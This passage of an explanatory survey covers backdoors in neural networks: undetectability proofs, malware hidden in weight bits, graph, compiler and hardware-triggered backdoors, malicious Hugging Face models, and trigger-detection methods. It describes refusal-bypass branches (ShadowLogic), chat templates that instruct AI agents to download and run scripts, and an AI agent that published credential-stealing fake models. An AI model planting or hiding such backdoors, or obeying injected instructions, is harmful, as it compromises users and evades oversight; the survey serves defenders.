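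The proof turns any backdoor detector into a solver for Sparse PCA. Scaling a set of rows and adding them to the weights of an ordinary classifier produces exactly a model from the clean reference if the rows are pure noise, and exactly a backdoored model if they contain the secret direction. A detector that can tell these models apart can therefore tell whether the rows contain the secret direction, which solves Sparse PCA. Like the signature proof, this one covers every efficient detector, including those whose designers know the full attack.

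Choudhary and colleagues prove that the best efficient tester's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, but not how quickly, so their result does not give a figure for any real network. They say that proving a rate would require a sharper version of the conjecture underlying Sparse PCA, and that known algorithms already rule out an advantage as small as the one in the signature theorem.

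They tested three types of network on three collections of pictures, nine configurations in all, with ten runs of each:

| Pictures | Network | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | Small convolutional network | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
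| SVHN (house numbers) | Small convolutional network | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Small convolutional network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The attack success rate exceeded 93% for every network on CIFAR-10 but was much less reliable on other datasets. On traffic signs, its standard deviation between runs was 24 to 29 percentage points.

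The backdoored networks lost between 0.2 and 9.1 percentage points of accuracy, whereas noise alone lowered it by at most 0.2 points. A tester who knew the original's accuracy could therefore tell many of the backdoored convolutional networks from the clean reference by measuring their accuracy, which is an efficient test. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns ever wider layers, but it suggests that networks of these sizes are too small for the guarantee to be of much use. The backdoors would be harder to detect this way in the vision transformers, which lost at most 1.4 points.

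Choudhary and colleagues also ran three existing detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, which all try to reconstruct a trigger. Their advantages averaged 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21 over the nine configurations, or 0.12 overall. These averages may be too high, because the calculation ignores the sign when a detector flags more clean models than backdoored ones, as Neural Cleanse did in four configurations. With only ten backdoored and ten clean models per configuration, a detector that guessed at random would also score above zero on average. UNICORN reached 0.5 in two configurations, but not consistently enough to be useful.

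### A defender who holds the original

The comparison with a noisy copy is the most disputed part of this theorem. Choudhary and colleagues argue that it does not weaken their result. The noisy copy gave the same answer as the original on 97.17% to 99.97% of test pictures, depending on the configuration, so, they reason, it has no backdoor and a sound detector must pass it. A detector that can't tell the noisy copy from the backdoored model must either pass both or wrongly flag the noisy copy. Eggen and colleagues object that models with noise added to their trained weights are no longer a naturally occurring set.

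The argument defeats a detector that is never allowed to flag a harmless model, but most defenders can accept some false alarms. If a test could recognise noise added to trained weights, a model-sharing site could reject every file that contained it, and hardly any honest developers would be affected. The theorem does not rule out such a test, because both sets of models in the proof contain the noise.

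A defender who has the original weights can easily detect the noise by subtracting one file from the other. The result is zero everywhere if the copy is genuine, but has random-looking differences in the final layers if somebody has used this attack. Even with the original weights, the defender can't tell whether those differences hide a backdoor. But they know the file is not the one the publisher released, which is usually reason enough to discard it.

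The theorem is more worrying for a buyer like the bank, whose supplier trained the model and never released an original, because the buyer has no original weights to compare against. Comparison also does little to show whether a model has a backdoor if the supplier has openly fine-tuned it.

Eggen and colleagues tried to build a backdoor without the noise. Their backdoor strengthens a direction that the trained network already uses to tell two kinds of image apart, so it adds less that is new to the model. Their claim covers only buyers who have no clean model for comparison. These buyers would have to tell clean weights from backdoored ones, and nobody can describe either kind mathematically. Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that this is infeasible in practice.

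### Distant inputs with nearly equal outputs

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a statistical guarantee of undetectability for networks with many layers, which holds against any amount of computing power. The first layer must reduce the input's n numbers to a much smaller number, m, by multiplying them by a random table A that training does not change. Training can set the later layers freely, as long as they neither stretch small differences very much nor squash large ones. Inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel brightness values.

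A layer that squeezes n numbers into m has to send some very different inputs to almost the same place. Finding such a pair is a hard problem for anyone who is simply given A. Snoogle makes it easy by choosing the answer first. It picks a secret list z, whose n entries are each +1 or −1, and then draws A at random from the tables for which Az is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

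so the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for x + z as for x, and the final outputs nearly agree.

The total variation distance between backdoored and honest models is at most about √(m/n), leaving out constants and logarithms. A simple test shows where this figure comes from. Square all the entries of A and add them up. For an honest table the total is mn on average. For a doctored table it is lower by about m, because the rows have almost no component along z. But chance alone moves the total by about √(2mn), so the shortfall is only

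m / √(2mn) = √(m/2n)

standard deviations. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no other test, fast or slow, can do much better than this one.

The strength of the backdoor grows roughly as 2^(n/m). For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, n is 10,000. If m is 100, √(m/n) is 0.1, and the best possible tester is right about 55% of the time. A buyer with one model learns almost nothing. Someone who examined about 800 models from the same dishonest supplier, each with a freshly drawn table, would find a combined shortfall of two standard deviations.

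With the same numbers, 2^(n/m) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The full formula divides this by √(nm), which is 1,000, and by a factor for the distortion introduced by the later layers. With a common type of unit, that factor can be 100 per layer. A five-layer network could still have a strength of about 10¹⁷, meaning that someone with the key can bring two outputs 10¹⁷ times closer together than any efficient outsider could.

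Real networks rarely compress their inputs so severely. In a demonstration on small pictures of clothing, Bogdanov and colleagues used a first layer that turned 784 numbers into 256. At that size, √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is only about 8, which the formula divides by 448, so the theorem guarantees practically nothing. They offer the demonstration only as a proof of concept.

Bogdanov and colleagues also attacked single layers that turned 100 numbers into 10, 20 or 30. The secret list gave outputs of around 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods got no lower than 0.03, which suggests a strength of about a billion. But outputs that small are smaller than the theorem allows, and a test given enough time could distinguish these tables from ones without a backdoor. They think it plausible that every efficient test would still fail, but leave the proof for later.

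The key would let Snoogle take one input and produce another, changed in every number, that the model treats as almost identical. That could do real harm in a system that compares pictures by the model's outputs, for instance by making an altered picture match one on file. But this is the only ability the key would give. It would not let Snoogle turn a refusal into an approval, and an attacker can't use this construction to plant a rule of their own choosing.

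### Whether the hardness assumptions still stand

Four of the five theorems below would no longer guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden if somebody found a fast enough algorithm for the right problem:

| Theorem | What the hiding depends on | What a fast algorithm would do |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine units | Lattice problems | Could expose the backdoor |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU units | Sparse PCA | Could expose the backdoor |
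| Kalavasis and colleagues | The assumptions behind obfuscation | Could expose the backdoor |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Sparse PCA | Could expose the backdoor |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | No unproved assumption | Would let outsiders find similar pairs of inputs, but not tell who had planted one |

AI systems overturned some long-standing beliefs of this kind in autumn 2026. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time in the worst case. Lance Fortnow's "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) describes the result. None of the backdoor theorems assumes this hypothesis. They assume only the weaker claim that certain other problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and the new 3-SAT method is faster than exponential but does not run in polynomial time.

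A more direct attack on lattice problems came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic announced an AI-found algorithm for certain structured lattices, whose points follow an extra algebraic pattern that makes encryption more efficient. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) concludes that two leading problems of this type, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. The algorithm's running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial, but Aaronson adds that its constants are apparently bad enough to make it impractical even on a large quantum computer.

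The white-box theorems rest on general lattices, which have no such pattern. Cryptographers who saw the work early report in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no better attack on general lattices, quantum or otherwise, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems built on either type of lattice. Other results in the same release strengthen the theoretical case for general lattices. Ryan (2026) also says in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

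General lattices have seen some progress too. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, gives a method for learning with errors (LWE), the problem that connects lattices to most of this cryptography. For some settings, it takes about

2^(n / ln ln n)

steps, apart from a constant in the exponent. For n = 1,000 that is roughly 2⁵¹⁷ instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is a large saving but still hopelessly slow.

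*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) uses the new results refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis to derive, under further conditions, faster attacks on several forms of Learning with Errors (LWE), a lattice problem. ChatGPT wrote the note with a lot of prompting from Smart. The note offers the derivation for mathematicians to review and does not claim a practical attack. Even if every step holds, the attacks would not run in polynomial time.

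The belief that Sparse PCA is hard is supported by another belief, the planted clique conjecture. If any two people in a population of a million know each other with probability one half, the largest group in which everybody knows everybody else will have a few dozen members by chance. Somebody could secretly create a larger group by picking 200 people and introducing them all to one another. According to the conjecture, no efficient method can reliably detect such a group when its size is well below the square root of the population, here 1,000. If the conjecture is right, Sparse PCA is also hard, at least for the settings that the backdoor proofs use.

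The conjecture was still unrefuted in research from autumn 2026. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for groups much smaller than √n, and that several broad families of methods provably fail. In November, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) based a form of public-key encryption on a version of the conjecture.

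All three assumptions therefore survive, but decades of failed human attempts to refute them are weaker evidence now that AI systems have begun to overturn such assumptions. General lattices are the safest of the three, because Anthropic's work included them and produced no better attack. Refuting the planted clique assumption would suit defenders, since little deployed cryptography depends on it and a fast algorithm might expose backdoors of the kind Choudhary and colleagues describe, including any already planted. A general break of lattices might likewise expose the backdoors in cosine networks, but it would also break much of the encryption that organisations are now adopting.

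### Standard language models

None of these theorems covers a program written by hand into an ordinary large language model. The random-feature proofs and Bogdanov and colleagues' proof require a first layer of random weights that is never trained, whereas a language model's first layer is trained. Choudhary and colleagues prove their result for the final layers of image classifiers and leave open whether a suitable trigger exists for text. Kalavasis and colleagues include language models, but only ones that contain obfuscated circuits even without a backdoor. The cryptographic circuits that Draguns and colleagues compiled into transformers come closest to a hand-written program, but Eggen and colleagues note that these do not achieve full white-box undetectability.

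A proof about ordinary language models is difficult partly because it would need a mathematical description of the weights that honest training produces, to compare backdoored weights against, and nobody has one. Choudhary and colleagues added noise to get a set of models that can be described mathematically, but developers don't release models of this kind.

The other difficulty is hiding a complicated program. Collins and colleagues point out that a backdoor that only has to pass black-box tests can contain any decision rule, whereas white-box hiding requires every weight to look like the product of honest training. The practical constructions meet that requirement, or come close to it, by planting only one secret direction or one secret list, with a fixed effect when the input moves along it. Sah's arithmetic circuits contain far more logic but are much easier to see. It may be possible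 to hide a complicated program in a standard language model from every efficient test, but nobody has proved it, so finding such a program by inspecting the weights is not known to be impossible.

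## Hidden data, and programs that sit outside the weights

A backdoor in the weights runs as part of the network's normal calculations. Someone who controls a model file can also use the weights to store data that the network ignores, or put malicious logic in the computation graph, the compiler or the instructions packaged with the model. Each of these requires a different kind of inspection.

### Spare digits

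A 32-bit weight has one bit for its sign, eight for its rough size and 23 for its digits. The last digits matter very little, like the final 6 in 0.37128456. Overwriting the last x bits with other data changes the weight by at most

(2ˣ − 1) / 2²³

of its own size. A model with N weights can hold Nx/8 bytes in this way. With 7 billion weights, which take up 28 GB at 32 bits each, the figures are:

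| Bits overwritten in each weight | Largest change to a weight | Data stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001% | 875 MB |
| 8 | 0.003% | 7 GB |
| 16 | 0.8% | 14 GB |
| 19 | 6% | 16.6 GB |

Many language models use 16-bit weights, which have less room for hidden data. The common bfloat16 format stores only seven bits for a weight's significant digits, so changing the last one can alter the weight by up to 0.8%, as much as overwriting the last 16 bits in the 32-bit format. In a model with 7 billion weights, one bit per weight still holds 875 MB, a sixteenth of the file.

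*Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) uses the term "steganographic capacity" for how much a model's weights can be altered before its performance suffers. It uses this capacity to make the model smaller by storing the weights with fewer bits, rather than to hide data.

StegoNet (2020) was an early demonstration that weights could carry malware. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) describe StegoNet's four methods. One overwrote low-order bits, which worked well in large networks but sharply reduced the performance of small ones as the amount of hidden data grew. Another overwrote whole weights and trained the rest of the network to compensate. The other two searched for weights that already resembled the data, and could store less of it.

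Wang, Liu and Cui replaced most of the bits in chosen units, since a trained network has more units than it needs. They fitted 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB image classifier, reducing its accuracy by at most 1%. On VirusTotal, a site that runs dozens of antivirus engines, at least half of the engines recognised each malware sample from the capacity tests, but none flagged the models containing malware.

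MaleficNet, which followed in 2022, spread the data across many weights and added error-correcting codes so that the hidden file could survive some damage. Wood and Stringer (2026) report in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* that MaleficNet embedded malware ranging from a few kilobytes to megabytes.

In *GrayShield*, Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026) hid two real malware files in four transformers with 86 to 125 million weights each. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point however many low-order bits of each weight they used. But the larger file was only 9 MB, which fits in about four million weights at 19 bits per weight, so the test doesn't show that someone could use 19 bits of every weight without harming the model.

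### Stored data needs a program to extract it

A file hidden in a model's weights runs only if a program outside the model reads the weights, reassembles the file and starts it. In Wang, Liu and Cui's scenario, this program is already on the victim's device. Wood and Stringer instead assume that a small routine runs when the model loads, for example because the file format allows code to run then.

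Malware hidden in a model's weights needs a separate program to extract it, but once it runs, it can do anything the user's account allows. A backdoor in the weights needs no such program, but it can only change the model's outputs.

Malware hidden in weights needs a separate program to extract it, so defenders can stop it by either removing the data or blocking that program. Safetensors, a format that holds only weights, prevents code from running during loading, but it doesn't stop a backdoor, which consists of weights.

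### Erasing the data without finding it

Detectors for hidden data can miss it. *MEASER* (2025) reports that a detector designed for general neural networks found none of the payloads that the paper's method had hidden in language models. Randomizing enough low-order bits to destroy those payloads also damaged the models.

Erasing data hidden in the low-order bits is much more reliable than detecting it. The GrayShield tool overwrites the last 19 bits of each weight in a transformer's main layers with a pattern unrelated to the original bits. In tests by Foundjem and colleagues, attempts to read the hidden file afterward got about half its bits right, which is no better than guessing. The model's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and the process took 54 milliseconds per model. Error-correcting codes did not help the attacker, because the new bits contain no information about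 the old ones.

The guarantee covers only the bits that the tool overwrites, so data hidden in higher-order bits would survive. Foundjem and colleagues tested only small models with 32-bit weights. Rounding the weights to eight bits erased the data about as well as overwriting them did, so the quantised models that many people already run have probably lost most of any data hidden in the low-order bits of the original weights.

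Wood and Stringer instead shuffle the weights. Suppose a unit computes 3h₁ + 5h₂ from two units in the layer before it. A defender can swap those two units, along with all their weights, so that the sum becomes 5h₂ + 3h₁. The result is the same, but the weights are in a different order in the file. A program that looks for hidden data in the original places will get nonsense, whichever bits the attacker used.

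An earlier version of this defence moved only about 60% of a language model's weights, whereas Wood and Stringer's moves all of them. They tested both versions on TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, against three published ways of hiding data, including MaleficNet's. Their shuffle made the data unrecoverable in every trial. The earlier version never removed data from the table of numbers that represents tokens, and in the attention layers it failed in 2% to 23% of trials, because a random shuffle sometimes leaves blocks of weights where they were. Wood and Stringer use only shuffles that leave nothing in place. They argue that their method defeats every published technique, but they tested it on only a few.

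Shuffling would not change the model's behaviour in exact arithmetic, but in practice, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. After shuffling, TinyLlama's top-ranked next token stayed the same about 99% of the time, and the shuffle disturbed the model less than three mild forms of quantisation did.

Both defences aim to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so neither protects against backdoors. A shuffled network computes the same function as before, including any hidden rule.

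### Extra branches in the computation graph

An attacker can also leave the weights alone and change the list of operations that uses them. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys this kind of attack. In the simplest case, the attacker adds a branch to the computation graph. The branch contributes nothing on ordinary inputs, but overrides the network's answer when the trigger appears.

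Retraining removes many ordinary backdoors, but it changes only the weights, so a branch outside them stays in place. The survey describes an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset all the weights of a backdoored image classifier and retrained it on clean pictures. The backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time. After the same treatment, a backdoor planted through poisoned training data worked less than 2% of the time.

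*ShadowLogic* applies the idea to language models. When the prompt begins with a chosen phrase, the altered graph adds a fixed direction to the model's internal numbers, which stops the model from refusing harmful requests. This resembles the edit that made Qwen loop less, except that the addition depends on a condition built into the graph.

A malicious graph can also let one user read or change the output meant for another, which weights normally can't do. Servers often process several users' requests together to save time, and an ordinary graph keeps those requests separate. Childress and colleagues cite work by Küchler and colleagues in which an altered graph broke that separation.

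In principle, a hidden branch is easier to find than a backdoor in the weights, because a computation graph has far fewer parts and each operation has a known meaning. But in a user study that the survey also attributes to Langford and colleagues, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed such a branch. Other designs divide the logic among several layers so that no single part looks suspicious.

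Checking the graph doesn't help if a tampered compiler adds the logic later, as in Clifford and colleagues' ImpNet attack. This logic checks for a very specific pattern in the input, and the compiled model is as accurate as before on ordinary inputs. According to Childress and colleagues, a defender would have to reverse-engineer the compiled machine code to find the trigger.

| What the attacker has hidden | What can reveal it | What is likely to miss it |
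|---|---|---|
| Data in low-order bits | Comparison with the original file; sometimes a specialised detector | Accuracy tests and antivirus scans |
| A branch in the graph | Comparison of the graph with the published architecture | Checks on the training data or weights |
| Logic added by a tampered compiler | Analysis of the compiled machine code | Any inspection of the model before compilation |

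Automated tools also have trouble with the last two rows. Childress and colleagues say that inspecting the graph or testing the model may catch an obvious branch but often misses more elaborate designs. Methods that prune suspicious weights or reconstruct triggers rarely deal with logic in the network's structure. Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a program behaves as specified, is promising but does not yet scale to large models.

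### The same weights on a different machine

Even a compiler that isn't malicious can change what a model does. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can affect the result. With numbers rounded to three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Compilers rearrange calculations to make them faster, and different chips round differently.

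Compiling a model normally changes its outputs very little. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compiled three image classifiers with three widely used compilers. The outputs changed by about a millionth at most, and every classifier gave the same answers as before on 100 random test pictures.

They then showed that an attacker could prepare a model in which these differences mattered. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After an official, unmodified compiler had processed the model, the trigger worked every time. On ordinary inputs, the model gave the same answers before and after, so comparing the two versions on normal test data would not have exposed the backdoor. The attack worked on six models, with three compilers and two kinds of hardware. (Chen and colleagues also cite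 earlier attacks in which a backdoor appears only after quantisation.)

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and found what they call natural triggers, which nobody had planted, in 31 of them. They searched for inputs on which the model's top two answers were almost tied, where even a tiny rounding difference can change the result. This is weak evidence of danger in those models, but it shows that compilation can't be assumed to preserve every decision.

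In two attacks from 2026, the trigger is the machine the model runs on. *FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) describes a backdoor that requires nothing unusual in the input. The model, a version of Qwen3-4B with two small adapters, behaves normally on most hardware but behaves as the attacker chose on one target platform. In one test, it wrote code with exploitable flaws there. The experiments covered NVIDIA graphics chips, Google's AI chips, and processors from Amazon and Alibaba.

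In November 2026 the security company CertiK presented *Weight2Shell*, a demonstration in which researchers typed "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex, a coding agent that had permission to run commands. When the model behind the agent ran on a Mac, the Calculator app opened. When it ran on an NVIDIA A100, a chip common in data centres, the agent replied politely and did nothing else. The weight files on the two machines were identical, and the model contained no check for the name of the device.

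CertiK traced the difference to how the machines handle extremely small numbers. When the researchers doubled 4,096 such numbers on each machine, the Mac always returned zero and the A100 always returned the correct result. They then trained a model to behave differently depending on which result it got. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) adds that the technique can also make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

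Both attacks used training, so neither shows that someone can write this kind of behaviour into the weights by hand. They still undermine a common way of checking models, in which one team tests a model on its own hardware and another confirms that the deployed file has the same digital fingerprint. A model can pass this check and still behave differently once deployed, because the fingerprint only confirms that the weights are the same.

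Defenders therefore need to test the version that users will run, after any quantisation and compilation and on the same kind of hardware. If the hardware or compiler changes, they need to test again. Such testing should work best against an attack like FloatDoor, because ordinary inputs on the affected platform can reveal the bad behaviour. Against the compiler attack, testers still have to find a trigger, and compiled models often lack the high-level description that would help testers inspect them.

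### What people have found on public repositories

On 26 November 2026 the security site Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious models from two accounts, as Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. All five were GGUF files, and their makers advertised them as having no safety restrictions.

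The attacks relied on chat templates, which are small programs stored with the model that turn a conversation into the exact text the model reads. A template can add instructions that the user never sees.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five model files. Two had a Windows trojan attached after the weights, in a part of the file that programs for running models ignore. Their templates instructed the model to begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the trojan if the user ran it. In the other three, the template added a fake instruction for AI agents to download and run a script whenever a user's message contained the words "What is". Loading the files alone was harmless.

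The words "What is" are a trigger, and to the user the result looks much like a backdoor. But the template checks for the trigger without involving the weights, and anyone who opened the template could have read the condition.

The models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Düzgün's title counts these as victims, although the article says that downloads are not people. Copies of the two trojan files downloaded before 26 November also had nothing to start the trojan, because the uploader added the malicious instructions to the templates only on that day, two to four days after uploading the files. Nobody knows how many computers were infected. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models. The delayed change to the templates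 is a reason to check every new version of a model, even if its repository passed an earlier check.

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three sites between late March and early May 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine and stayed undetected for three days, by which time it had 108 downloads.

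The tool ModelShield loads and runs each model while recording requests to the operating system, such as opening files or connecting to the internet. It then separates the model's requests from those of the surrounding software. Four scanners that search files for suspicious code without running them caught between 29% and 93% of the 41 models.

Some malicious "models" contain no neural network. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models on Hugging Face to steal passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the first machine compromised was the one the agent was running on. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog saw no sign of real victims.

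Evidence of hidden branches in public models is less clear. Protect AI's Guardian scanner examined 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings of all kinds in 51,700 models. Some were graphs that appeared to contain a backdoor. In their 2025 survey, Childress and colleagues call these branches suspicious but unconfirmed, because no public analysis at the time had shown that anyone could trigger one.

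None of these reports describes a confirmed malicious program in the weights themselves. Wood and Stringer say the payloads in real attacks have typically been in code and data separate from the weights. The closest case is the GPT-J model that Mithril Security edited and uploaded in 2023 as a demonstration.

The scans are poor evidence that such programs are absent, because they check for other things. ModelShield reports a model only when the model takes a harmful action on the computer, so it would not flag a classifier that approves the wrong loans. Malspark's cleaning tool rebuilds a GGUF file with the same weights, which would preserve any backdoor in them. Attackers may also have had little reason to try anything so elaborate, since the two files with a trojan attached were downloaded more than 1,900 times within five days of the first upload.

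## Looking for the trigger by running the model

A defender who can't recognise a hidden program in the weights can still run the model and look for an input that sets the program off. Most such detectors try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input change with a suspiciously strong effect. Nearly all of them use the weights to steer the search, so they need white-box access. No such search can find a trigger that contains a digital signature, but most published backdoors respond to a patch, a word or a phrase, which a search can realistically find.

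### Scoring a detector

A detector usually gives each model a score, and its user flags every model that scores above some threshold. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that are flagged. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both.

Suppose a site hosts 1,000,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor. A detector that catches 95% of backdoored models, with a false positive rate of 1%, gives these results:

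| | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, which is under 1%. In general, if p is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When backdoors are this rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, f. A perfect detection rate would add only five correct alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, f would have to fall to about one in 10,500. A detector that flags none of n clean models could still have a false positive rate of about 3/n, so researchers would need to test roughly 32,000 clean models without a single false alarm to show that f is that low.

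The same detector is much more useful to someone who already has grounds for suspicion. If one in ten of a supplier's models has a backdoor, 91% of the alarms are correct. The large site could also run a second test on the flagged models. If that test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 90 backdoored and 100 clean models would remain, few enough for people to examine. But a clean model falsely flagged by one detector may well be flagged by another, so more clean models could remain.

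Researchers often report a single figure, the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. A detector with a high AUROC can still produce too many false alarms. If it scored 1% of clean models above every backdoored one and ranked the rest correctly, its AUROC would be 99%, but a user on the site above would have to check 9,999 clean models before reaching the first backdoored one.

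### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) described a way to reconstruct triggers in image classifiers, and later work still uses it as a baseline. Getting a classifier to answer "stop" for any picture of a road sign normally means changing a lot of the picture, but if a backdoor makes it answer "stop" whenever it sees a small white square, changing a few pixels is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier put every picture in a given class, and repeats this for each class.

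The search combines a picture x with a pattern Δ:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

For each pixel, m lies between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it with the pattern). The search adjusts m and Δ together to minimise

classification error + λ × (sum of all the m's)

The error is low when the network assigns the altered pictures to the chosen class, and λ sets the penalty for a large patch. Because pixel values can change gradually, the search can calculate which small adjustment would help most, make it, and repeat the process many times.

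Neural Cleanse then checks whether one class needs an unusually small patch. Suppose the patches for the ten digits cover 12, 52, 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70 and 75 pixels. The median is 61, and the median distance from it is 5.5. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 gives about 8.2, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The smallest patch is 49 pixels below the median, so its anomaly index is 49/8.2, or about 6. Wang and colleagues flag any class whose patch is smaller than the median and has an index above 2.

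Six backdoored classifiers for digits, traffic signs and faces all had an index above 3, while the matching clean models stayed below 2. In one face recogniser, the method also flagged 23 people whose classes had no backdoor. That model had 1,283 classes, and the full search took 5.2 hours on one graphics chip. Dropping unpromising classes early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

The reconstructed patches worked at least as well as the originals but didn't always match them. In four of the models, the patch appeared in the same place as the original trigger and was somewhat smaller. In the other two, whose makers had designed the trigger to excite particular units, it appeared in a different part of the picture. One of these patches had a total size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the real trigger. The defender had found a way to set off the backdoor that its maker may not have known about.

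All six models acquired their backdoors through training, but the method doesn't depend on that. It searches for a shortcut, and a classifier edited by hand to respond to a square in the corner of an image, like those of Hong and colleagues, also has one. The method is less suited to triggers that aren't compact patches, and it did poorly on Choudhary and colleagues' classifiers with altered weights.

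### The 2022 contest

The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, tested whether detectors could cope with backdoors meant to be hard to find. The organisers' report, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, describes how they started from clean image classifiers and trained backdoors into them while keeping the models similar to clean ones. Contestants had three main tasks:

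| Task | Best result | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Tell backdoored models from clean ones | AUROC of 99.98% | 73.7% |
| Name the class that the trigger produces | 98.6% correct | 55.7% |
| Mark where the trigger patch goes | 28.4% overlap | 6.6% |

The overlap score is the area the real and predicted patches share, divided by the total area they cover together. For two patches of equal size, a score of 28.4% means that a little under half of each patch overlaps the other. So the best teams could nearly always tell that a model had a backdoor and what the backdoor did, but they had only a rough idea of the trigger.

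In a separate track, contestants designed backdoors to escape a set of known detectors, and one strong detector did no better than chance against the best entries. The organisers then used one of the winning methods to build 1,000 new networks and invited contestants to find the backdoored ones. Two teams scored 100%, while Neural Cleanse scored 60.3%. A backdoor that evades existing detectors may therefore be easy for later ones to find.

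Contestants in the detection track had 1,000 labelled networks to learn from, half of them backdoored in the same ways as the test networks. The winning team trained a detector on simple statistics of the weights. A defender who downloads one unfamiliar model has no such set of labelled networks. The result is also poor evidence about hand-written programs, because all the backdoors in the detector's examples were produced by training, and it may have learned to recognise traces that this training leaves in the weights.

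### Why text is harder to search

Neural Cleanse relies on two features of image classifiers that language models lack. First, a search can adjust pixels gradually, but it can't move from one word to another in small steps. It can estimate which replacement word would help, but then has to try whole words to check the estimate. Second, an image classifier has a fixed list of classes to check one by one, whereas a language model's planted response could be any text.

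As shown earlier, an exhaustive search can't cover triggers of more than a few tokens. A language model also responds strongly to many strings that nobody planted. If a search finds gibberish that makes a model misbehave, the defender may have found the trigger, a variant of it, or an ordinary weakness that a clean model would also have.

In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) first narrow down the tokens and search for candidate triggers. They then test each candidate with reworded prompts that keep the same meaning and with specially chosen perturbations. They call this verification stage critical for separating real triggers from other strings with similar effects.

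Triggers are easier to find in language models that only choose among a few labels, because a defender can again search one label at a time. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several search methods on poisoned classifiers built from the Qwen3 and Flan-T5 models. Older methods reconstructed the one-token trigger "mb" well in some tests and failed in others. They did much worse than the paper's own method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". Results were also mixed in a long-running US government programme on poisoned models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports that trigger reconstruction performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds.

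### A thousand triggers in one model

The 2023 challenge moved to language models. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model, to give 100 planted responses, each with ten different triggers. Contestants received all the responses and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80. One track used a version of Pythia with 1.4 billion weights, and another used a version with 6.9 billion.

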